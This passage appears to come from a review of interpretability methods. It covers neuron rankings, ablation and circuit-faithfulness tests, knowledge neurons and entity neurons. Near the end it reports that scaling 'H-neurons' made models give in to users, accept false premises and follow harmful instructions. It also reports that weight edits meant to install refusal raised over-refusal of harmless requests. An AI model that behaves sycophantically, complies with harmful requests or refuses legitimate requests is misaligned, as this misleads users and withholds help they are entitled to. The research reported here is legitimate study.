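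Two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, measured as IoU, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the sets are of equal size, two tasks share roughly 23% of their neurons in the first case and 6% in the second. Both overlaps are far above the 0.1% expected by chance, but even related tasks rely mostly on different neurons. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was largest among the very highest-ranked neurons. With the top 5% of neurons, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap between domains.

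To test whether the neurons matter as their scores suggest, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and, during a second task, replaced their activations with values from an altered prompt. The altered prompt was a version of the second task's prompt with a different correct answer. Accuracy on the second task fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

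| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The size of the drops also depends on the intervention, because the replacement values push the model towards a wrong answer. With mean ablation in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning was 8.0 points instead of 32.9, but the contrast between domains remained.

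Attribution alone would have shown only that each task has important neurons. The interventions across tasks also show that many of these neurons are selective, since performance drops on tasks of one kind and hardly drops on others. The interventions don't show what any single neuron computes, and the study did not label individual neurons.

The overlap between tasks in the same domain doesn't seem to come only from similar wording. Groups based on neuron overlap matched the four domains much better than groups based on prompt similarity. Neuron overlap scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. In GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but fails at the reasoning tasks, only the language tasks formed a clear group.

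These controls don't cover the answers. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number, and several of the physical reasoning tasks share a template that ends in a one-word label. The researchers scored neurons at the last position before the answer, where some neurons may help to choose between answers of a particular kind, whatever the reasoning. GPT-2 usually prefers the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem, so it may lack those neurons too. Giving tasks from different domains the same answer format, and labelling the neurons those tasks share, would help to show whether the neurons respond to the reasoning or to the kind of answer.

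## Testing whether a ranking is right

If a ranking of components is right, removing the lowest-ranked ones should do little harm to the behaviour, and removing the highest-ranked ones should do a lot. A fairly small set of the highest-ranked components should also produce the behaviour without the rest. Checking these predictions takes only a few interventions on large groups of components, so it is practical even when patching every component separately is not.

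### Removing components in order

The usual test starts by removing the lowest-ranked 10% of components and measuring the damage, then repeats this with larger shares. After restoring the network, one does the same from the top of the ranking. Removing from the bottom is the harder test to pass. A network may break when it loses a handful of essential components, so even a poor ranking can do great damage from the top, but removing 30% from the bottom is safe only if the ranking puts almost nothing essential there.

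In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on five base models: three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They removed a neuron by setting its row of a weight matrix and its bias to zero, which fixes one output of an attention or MLP projection at zero for every token. They compared seven ways of ranking the neurons. Four use no attribution: random order, the average size of the neuron's weights, Wanda (which also considers the size of the weights' inputs) and the average size of the neuron's activation. Of the other three, one uses integrated gradients, another uses a form of relevance propagation, and the third is a consensus that combines the ranks from those two.

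Eswar and colleagues measured the damage mainly as perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token given only the earlier ones. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, the same as a uniform choice among ten tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so assigning every token the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000.

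The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Rank stability is the correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and scores computed from 128.

| Ranking | Rank stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
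| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

Stability was misleading here, though researchers often treat it as a sign that a ranking is reliable. The ranking by mean activation hardly changed with more data, yet removing the neurons it ranked as unimportant made the model perform worse than uniform guessing. The integrated gradients ranking was slightly less stable but far more accurate. A few samples are enough to estimate a neuron's average activation, but that average is a poor guide to how much later layers depend on the neuron.

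Eswar and colleagues combine the two tests into a validity gap, the perplexity after removing from the top of the ranking minus the perplexity after removing from the bottom. By this measure mean activation looks like a moderately good ranking, with a gap of 790,875 compared with 1.4 million for integrated gradients. Subtraction works poorly here because further increases in perplexity mean little once a model does worse than guessing. Dividing the first perplexity by the second separates the rankings much better, giving a ratio of about 7 for mean activation and about 14,000 for integrated gradients.

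Even with the best rankings, removing 30% of the neurons did substantial damage. After the team removed the neurons that the consensus ranked lowest, Llama's average accuracy on eight ordinary tests was 39%, compared with about 28% for random guessing.

Removal tests can overlook redundant components. In network A, h1 and h2 tie for first by conductance, but removing h1 alone leaves the output at 0.7. Zhang and Wang point out that single-component scores leave out interactions between components, so a ranking that correctly predicts the effect of removing each component alone may still do badly when several are removed at once. Perplexity on general text measures general usefulness, so it can't show whether a ranking has found the neurons behind a particular behaviour.

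### Keeping only the top set, then removing it

One can test a ranking for a particular behaviour by treating the top k components as a circuit. Ablating everything else gives the circuit's faithfulness (ideally 1), and ablating only the circuit gives its completeness (ideally 0). Both scores measure the model's output metric on a scale where 0 is its value with everything ablated and 1 is its value in the full model. Arora and colleagues used these scores to compare neurons with SAE features.

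In network A, with baseline activations of 0 as the replacement values, F is 0 with everything ablated and 0.7 in the full network.

| Circuit | F with only the circuit | Circuit faithfulness | F without the circuit | Circuit completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.0 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 1.0 | 1.43 | −0.3 | −0.43 |
| h1 and h3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.43 |
| h1, h2 and h3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

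The circuit of h1 and h3 is perfectly faithful, although it leaves out h2, which does the same work as h1. The circuit of h2 and h3 would be equally faithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that many circuits can be equally faithful, but a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. In this example, only the full set of three neurons meets both conditions.

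Averaging circuit faithfulness over prompts can also hide errors. A circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest may score exactly 1. Computing faithfulness separately for each prompt avoids this but produces some extreme scores. If the full model's metric changes by 0.1 between two matched prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.3, the faithfulness is 3, though the changes differ by only 0.2. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that most extreme scores arose this way, on prompts where the model's own behaviour was weak.

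Removing the whole circuit is a simplified test of its completeness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that Wang and colleagues' original definition required the circuit and the full model to give similar outputs whichever of the circuit's components were removed from both. A circuit of 20 components has about a million subsets to remove, so researchers could only test a sample. A single removal is more practical, but it doesn't test whether the circuit and the model respond similarly when only some of those components are removed.

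Backup components complicate this test because they can make a correct circuit look unnecessary. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of patching GPT-2 small's name movers, the heads that copy the correct name in the IOI task. The main name movers scored 0.14, while their backups scored 0.74. When the researchers averaged over tests that also held some later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

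Removing a circuit may also damage a task simply because the circuit contains components that every task needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore remove the same circuit while the model does other tasks. Their measure "kill" equals 1 minus circuit completeness when both use the same replacement values. Their measure of specificity is

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

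On Qwen3-1.7B, a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients matched the strongest methods on the kill score for four of five tasks. On three tasks its net score was negative, meaning that removing the circuit harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the task the circuit was meant to explain. The method tended to rank the same heads highest regardless of the task.

### Comparing with random components from the same layers

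A ranking can pass all these tests if its top neurons are in the right layers, even if they are no better than neurons picked at random from those layers. To rule this out, one compares the top neurons with a random set that has the same number in each layer.

Eswar and colleagues ran this control for removing the lowest-ranked 30% in Llama 3.1 8B. For integrated gradients, removing random rows from the same layers gave a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the rows it had selected, so its choice of rows within layers was clearly informative. For relevance propagation, the random rows gave 459 and the selected rows 830, so its choice within layers was worse than random. Its advantage over mean activation in this test therefore seems to come from its choice of layers.

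Many studies use an easier control, comparing a circuit with random sets of connections drawn from the whole network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. Such sets are easy to beat because most connections in a language model contribute little to any one task.

Eswar and colleagues also used matched random rows when they tested whether zeroing rows could make an instruction-tuned model refuse harmful requests that it would otherwise answer. They measured how strongly the model favoured the opening words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer, using matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They zeroed the rows that most promoted compliance on the harmful prompts but not on the harmless ones, leaving in place rows that mattered for ordinary text. The table gives refusal rates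 for harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, with rows selected by relevance propagation.

| Type of request | Selected rows removed | Random rows from the same layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

So the choice of rows mattered as well as the choice of layers. The edits to the hate and crime categories are the most convincing, because they removed only 2% of the rows and kept refusals of the matched harmless prompts to 8% or less. But these edits also raised refusals on a harder set of harmless requests from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points. The medical and legal edits removed 10% of the rows and ruined the model's general abilities, so they are weak evidence that the selected rows are specific to refusal.

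Rows chosen by integrated gradients could also install refusal, but they were largely different from those chosen by relevance propagation. The top 1% of rows from the two methods had an IoU of only 3–6% in all four models tested, compared with about 0.5% for relevance propagation and a random selection. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient. They don't claim, and their results don't show, that any of these sets is necessary or is *the* mechanism of refusal.

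### Repeating the test on new data

A ranking may fit quirks of the prompts used to produce it, so the final test needs new prompts, both to test the existing ranking and to compute a new one to see how much it changes.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much circuits change when the prompts change. They used versions of attribution patching that score connections, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. For each task they drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement (the bootstrap) and found a circuit from each. The average IoU between two circuits was 0.56, at which two circuits of the same size would share about 72% of their connections. With paraphrased prompts instead of resampled ones, the average IoU was 0.80.

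The instability arises partly because a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half the mean, and with attribution patching it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts shrinks the error to a tenth of the standard deviation, but even small errors can move connections near the cut-off in or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline connections may explain some of the instability, and that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core.

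Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, changing both the averaging of scores and the replacement values reduced the IoU with the reference circuit to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three. However, some of the circuits in these comparisons were already poor explanations of the model. On the IOI task, every circuit disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more, and one would not expect a failed explanation to be stable.

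Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average IoU over at least 100 bootstrap samples, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. This would be useful, but the audit by Eswar and colleagues shows that a stable ranking can still be badly wrong.

Better scores can make circuits somewhat more stable. Wu and colleagues replaced the usual score for connections with conductance. The usual score multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path between the two inputs, which can rank connections in the wrong order. Suppose the output is the sum of two branches, y₁² and 0.8y₂, where y₁ = x², y₂ = x and x goes from 0 to 1. The first branch contributes 1 and the second 0.8. The usual score gives the second branch 0.8 but the first only 0.67, because the first branch's gradient, 2x², averages 2/3. Conductance gives the correct values, 1 and 0.8.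 Across new samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits chosen by conductance overlapped at least as much as those chosen by the usual score.

Better scoring won't help if the model uses different components for different wordings. Wu and colleagues computed a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap with paraphrases, but the two results may be compatible because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. It is safer to hold out entire templates for testing, as well as individual prompts.

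### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, is a standard way to compare methods for finding circuits. Its circuit track covers four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

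Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. MIB gives everything outside the circuit its activations from a matched prompt, then computes circuit faithfulness with the logit difference as the metric. It summarises the results in two numbers:

- CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
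- CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. The ideal is 0.

CPR and CMD can favour different rankings of the same neurons. In network A, the order h1, h2, h3 gives faithfulness values of 1.43, 1.43 and 1 as the circuit grows. Moving h3 to second place changes them to 1.43, 1 and 1. If the empty circuit has a value of 0 and straight lines join the points, the first order has the better CPR (1.12 against 0.98) and the second has the better CMD (0.21 against 0.35). CPR is higher when the circuit leaves out h3, which lowers the output, even though the real network includes it.

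*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an early competition on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives some results for IOI in GPT-2 small on the private test set.

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 0.03 |
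| Average of four methods' scores | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| Preference for connections whose scores keep the same sign | 1.89 | 0.02 |

A curve with an average height of 2.43 has an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43, so the CPR and CMD in the third row must come from different circuits. Keeping only helpful components raises CPR, while keeping some that oppose the answer can bring CMD closer to 0. The new methods improved on the older ones, mostly by modest amounts.

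By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution, which learns the order in which to keep components, topped the leaderboard. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task.

A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. The score can go above 1 because replacing components that oppose the right answer can increase the logit difference, which has no upper limit. An average of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full models did. That is impressive for a method that trains on the logit difference itself, but it isn't evidence that the circuits reproduce how the models normally work.

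Arora and colleagues themselves point out this problem and another. CPR measures area on a linear scale of circuit size, so circuits with at least half the components determine half the score, and those with up to 1% determine less than a hundredth of it. A random ranking gets about 0.25 only because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

They propose a measure called compactness. Let A(k) be the share of prompts on which the circuit of size k gives the right answer a higher logit than the matched prompt's answer. Then

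compactness = Σᵢ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) · [A(kᵢ) + A(kᵢ₊₁)]/2 ÷ (log kₙ − log k₁)

The sum runs over neighbouring circuit sizes, from the smallest, k₁, to the largest, kₙ. A(k) can't exceed 1, so overshooting doesn't raise the score. The logarithms give each tenfold increase in size equal weight, so with sizes from 0.1% to 100%, circuits of up to 1% now determine a third of the score. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution was ahead of integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly behind for others, so its lead was much less clear than on CPR. Training it with more emphasis on small circuits put it ahead but lowered its CPR score somewhat.

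Compactness still measures only the effect of keeping the circuit, and it counts a narrow preference for the right answer the same as a strong one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, with those that Arora and colleagues had released, on twelve combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution's faithfulness rose earlier as circuits grew, but most of its lead in CPR came from overshooting. The total of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution and 9.1 for JuntaLearner, which also did better on kill and net.

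The methods do best on the tests they optimise for. During training, Matryoshka Attribution replaces everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner replaces the circuit itself, as the kill test does. For disabling a behaviour, kill and net are therefore more informative than rank on the MIB leaderboard.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Testing a circuit's faithfulness involves replacing everything outside it, which changes the inputs to the components inside. The circuit may therefore score well because it happens to work with the replacement values. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

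In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the faithfulness score ranks the wrong circuit higher. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how similar its output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, except in the greater-than task, where any valid year counted. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on this second measure.

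Among circuits that four automated methods found for four language-model tasks, the score misranked 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, when replacement values came from other prompts. Choosing at random would misrank about half, so the score is informative but far from dependable. The choice of replacement value mattered a great deal in a further test on circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing published ones. For the greater-than task, the score misranked 4% of pairs with values from other prompts and 53% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit matched the standard 26 percentage points less often, on average.

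To test whether altered inputs cause misrankings, researchers selected 100 persistent ones and restored some of the signals the circuits would have received in the intact model. In 96 cases, the score then ranked the better circuit higher. This is good evidence that altered inputs contribute to the problem, though 100 selected cases can't show what share of all misrankings are due to altered inputs.

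Geng and colleagues also measured a circuit's agreement with the full model while replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. A circuit that scores higher on this test reproduces more of the full model's answers under those conditions, but it may still compute them differently than the full model does.

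## What a high score does not prove

After finding a high-scoring neuron, researchers often say that the model needs it, that it represents a concept or that it stores a fact. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The table checks six separate claims about h1 in network A, where F = min(h1 + h2, 1) − 0.1 h3. At x = 1, with a baseline of 0, h1 has a conductance of 0.5.

| Claim about the neuron | Evidence it needs | h1 in network A |
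|---|---|---|
| It influences the output | An intervention on the neuron changes the output in some stated setting | True: with h2 at 0, raising h1 from 0 to 1 raises F by 1.0 |
| It is necessary | Removing the neuron alone breaks the behaviour | False: at x = 1, setting h1 to 0 leaves F at 0.7 |
| It is sufficient | Activating the neuron alone produces the behaviour in a run that lacks it, and activating control neurons doesn't | True: at x = 0, setting h1 to 1 raises F from 0 to 1.0 |
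| It is the only such neuron | A search for other neurons that do the same job finds none | False: h2 does the same job |
| It represents a concept | Its activation follows the concept across varied inputs, including inputs without the concept | True of x, but equally true of h2 and h3 |
| It stores a fact | Its own weights supply the information, which was not already in its input | False: h1 only copies x |

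So h1 influences the output without being necessary. In language models, self-repair can also hide the contribution of a neuron that the normal run uses.

The hardest claim to establish is that a neuron stores a fact. Suppose an early layer computes the answer "Paris" and a later neuron only passes it on. Ablating the later neuron may ruin the answer, and restoring it may bring the answer back, even though the fact is stored in the early layer's weights.

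### How Dai and colleagues identified knowledge neurons

The best-known claim that neurons store facts comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which studied BERT with fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Geva and colleagues had earlier compared an MLP block to a memory, in which the first weight matrix recognises a pattern and the second adds a matching vector to the residual stream. Dai's team hypothesised that some hidden MLP neurons store facts in this way.

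Their score for a neuron is

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's actual activation, P(v) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is v, and P′ is the derivative of P. They approximated the integral with 20 steps. The formula as written changes only one neuron and holds the others fixed, so the exact integral is P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. In network A, the same formula applied to F gives both h1 and h2 a score of 0, so it might miss a fact that either of two neurons could supply.

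A high score on one prompt could come from a neuron that handles grammar or a particular word. To filter out such neurons, the team compared about nine wordings of each fact:

1. Score every hidden MLP neuron at the position of the blank, for each wording.
2. For each wording, keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that remain for more than 70% of the wordings.

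They then raised or lowered the 70% threshold for each relation, such as "capital of", until its facts averaged between two and five neurons. The average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore partly reflects this target and doesn't show that a fact occupies about four neurons.

The table compares these neurons with neurons that the team chose by activation and filtered in the same way.

| Measure | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
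|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when the neurons are set to 0 | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when their activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The neurons also responded to new text from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both halves of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the first half. The two neurons for Ireland's capital were much more active on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" than on sentences that mentioned Dublin and Ireland without saying that Dublin is the capital.

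This is good evidence that the neurons influence the answer and are fairly specific to the fact, but weaker evidence that they are necessary. A 29% drop would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which may still leave the right answer as the most likely one.

In the experiment that came closest to testing whether neurons store facts, Dai and colleagues changed BERT's weights. They took the vector that each selected neuron adds to the residual stream, subtracted the old answer's embedding and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. They called this a proof of concept. But adding a large copy of a word's embedding to an active neuron's output could promote that word whether or not the neuron stored the original fact.

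### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a rule of grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* English uses the determiners "this" and "that" with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT they found one neuron for the singular determiners and another for the plural ones. The plural neuron passed the filter for every pair of noun and plural determiner they tested, so plurality is at least as well localised as most facts.

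Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several" and "both", and of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but usually appears with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron's effect reflects how often words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons that the method found also had a limited effect, reversing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices across four sets of agreement sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

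Niu and colleagues also tested ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a more effective method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME rewrites one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still named Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP weights hold patterns of word use, which do not amount to knowledge.

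Their grammar result shows that the method finds neurons that matter to a prediction, whether or not the prediction is factual, so it can't by itself show that a neuron stores facts. The neurons it finds for facts may still store them, since MLP blocks may store both facts and habits of grammar. Whether the edits in the ROME examples changed a stored fact depends on what storing a fact means. If it means storing a link from "capital of Canada" to "Ottawa", a one-way link is enough. If it means storing something the model can use in either direction and in any wording, these edits did not change a stored fact.

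### Finding a fact and editing it are different problems

If a fact is stored in one place, editing that place should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To find which layers carried each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's name and then restores the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of several layers and compared the results.

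Tracing barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13).

Part of the reason is that ROME worked at nearly every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at the other layers Hase and colleagues tested, except for the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

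These experiments compared layers, so they don't directly test Dai and colleagues' neurons. But they undermine the common practice of confirming a localisation by editing the chosen place and pointing to the changed answer. If an edit works in most places, its success in one is weak evidence that the fact was there. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where the network carries the information in a normal run, while editing shows where an intervention can override it.

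Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, propose a further explanation, that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the retrieval has to pass through, which need not be where the fact is stored. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At the position of the name, they replaced the activations in some layers with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates, and looked for a set of layers that was enough to produce "German" but would not be enough if any layer were removed from it. For most facts, the set contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one alternative set also worked. The alternatives were longer and ended deeper in the network.

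### A small replication in GPT-2

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) raises a stronger objection to knowledge neurons. It applies Dai's attribution method to the last MLP block of GPT-2 small and takes the 20 neurons with the highest attribution for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, although neurons that store different facts should differ from prompt to prompt.

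Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh concludes that these neurons push the model towards common function words such as "the", and that removing them lets through factual information that attention has already brought in. On this account, the neurons affect how the model uses the information but don't store it.

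This study covers one block in one small model, with 20 prompts, and its design limits what it shows about the original claim. Balogh used 20 neurons per prompt, many more than the four or so that Dai and colleagues kept after comparing wordings. Some of the recurring neurons are active on about 80% to 90% of all tokens, so mean ablation would be a fairer test than setting them to zero. The last block is also an unlikely place to find facts in a GPT model, because earlier studies found that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers contribute most to recalling them. Balogh did not find the same control structure in any other layer, and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

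The replication shows that a neuron with a high integrated-gradients score can still have a general role. Calling a neuron specific to a fact therefore requires first checking whether it also scores highly for unrelated facts. Dai and colleagues made this check in BERT, and their figure of 0.09 shared neurons is the best answer to Balogh's objection.

### The best defence of stored facts

The broad claim that MLP blocks help store facts has considerable support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) points to a long series of studies that read or edit facts in these blocks, and calls this strong evidence for the claim. But it is a much weaker claim than saying that four particular neurons store the capital of Ireland.

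Defenders of the narrower claim can reply that one fact may be stored in several places. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) described what it called degenerate knowledge neurons, a term borrowed from biology for different parts that can do the same job. The model can express the fact as long as at least one of them is active. Each may also help with other facts, so deleting one could leave the first fact intact and damage another.

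Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the idea from pairs of neurons to sets of any size. They started with the knowledge neurons for a fact, grouped them by how strongly the weights connect them, and kept each group that could express the fact on its own. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. The probability changed little as they suppressed more groups, then dropped sharply when they suppressed the last one.

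h1 and h2 behave this way in network A. The pattern explains why suppressing a few knowledge neurons often fails to change an answer, and why a neuron can fail a test of necessity yet belong to a set that the fact depends on. However, Chen and colleagues selected groups that could express the fact alone, so some of the pattern comes from the selection. Defending storage this way also means giving up the claim that any one set is *the* location of the fact. It makes storage harder to refute too, because a failed ablation can always be explained by another group that remains.

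The most striking recent evidence for specialised neurons concerns people and places instead of single facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", each of which would respond to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the MLP neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation at the end of the name. The score was

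S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation of the activation)

with each neuron's activation first standardised against ordinary prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the chosen neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 is recall for an unknown name. Recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test.

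The team then replaced names with "X" in 109 questions that the model could normally answer. They gave X the average activations of many entities and switched on one entity's neuron. A correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron or none.

This is strong evidence that one neuron can be enough to make the model recall facts about an entity, given the rest of the network. But Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each entity from a range of 1 to 200, which made success more likely. Multiplying by −3 adds the opposite of the neuron's usual output, so it tests more than whether the model needs the neuron. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

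Some of the neurons may also respond to words more than to entities. The list gives the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, for Troy and Helen of Troy, and for Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the team measured activation at the end of the name. In other cases, though, a single neuron was active for misspellings, acronyms and translations of a name, which is hard to explain by spelling alone.

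Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to circuits spread through the model. A neuron that responds to mentions of Obama and triggers the retrieval of many facts about him need not store any of them. The evidence so far supports the view that MLP neurons affect which facts a model outputs, sometimes very precisely, but it doesn't establish that the model stores a fact in the neurons an attribution method ranks highest.

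### Hallucination neurons

A similar dispute concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models for neurons that predict hallucinations. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each MLP neuron, they divided the size of the vector it added by the size of the block's whole output. This ratio measures how large a neuron's contribution is within its block, not its effect on the answer.

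They then trained a linear probe with L1 regularisation, which set most of the weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights, fewer than 0.1% of the total, "H-Neurons". On trivia questions from TriviaQA, a probe on these neurons correctly classified 78.4% of Mistral 7B's answers as right or wrong, compared with 61.7% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. The approach also worked on most other datasets and models, but for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, it scored 43.1%, below both chance and the random-neuron probe.

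Gao and colleagues next multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user who challenged a correct answer, and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to put satisfying a request ahead of truth or safety. The trend was not steady in every model, and they acknowledge that scaling the activations alone is not enough to control hallucination.

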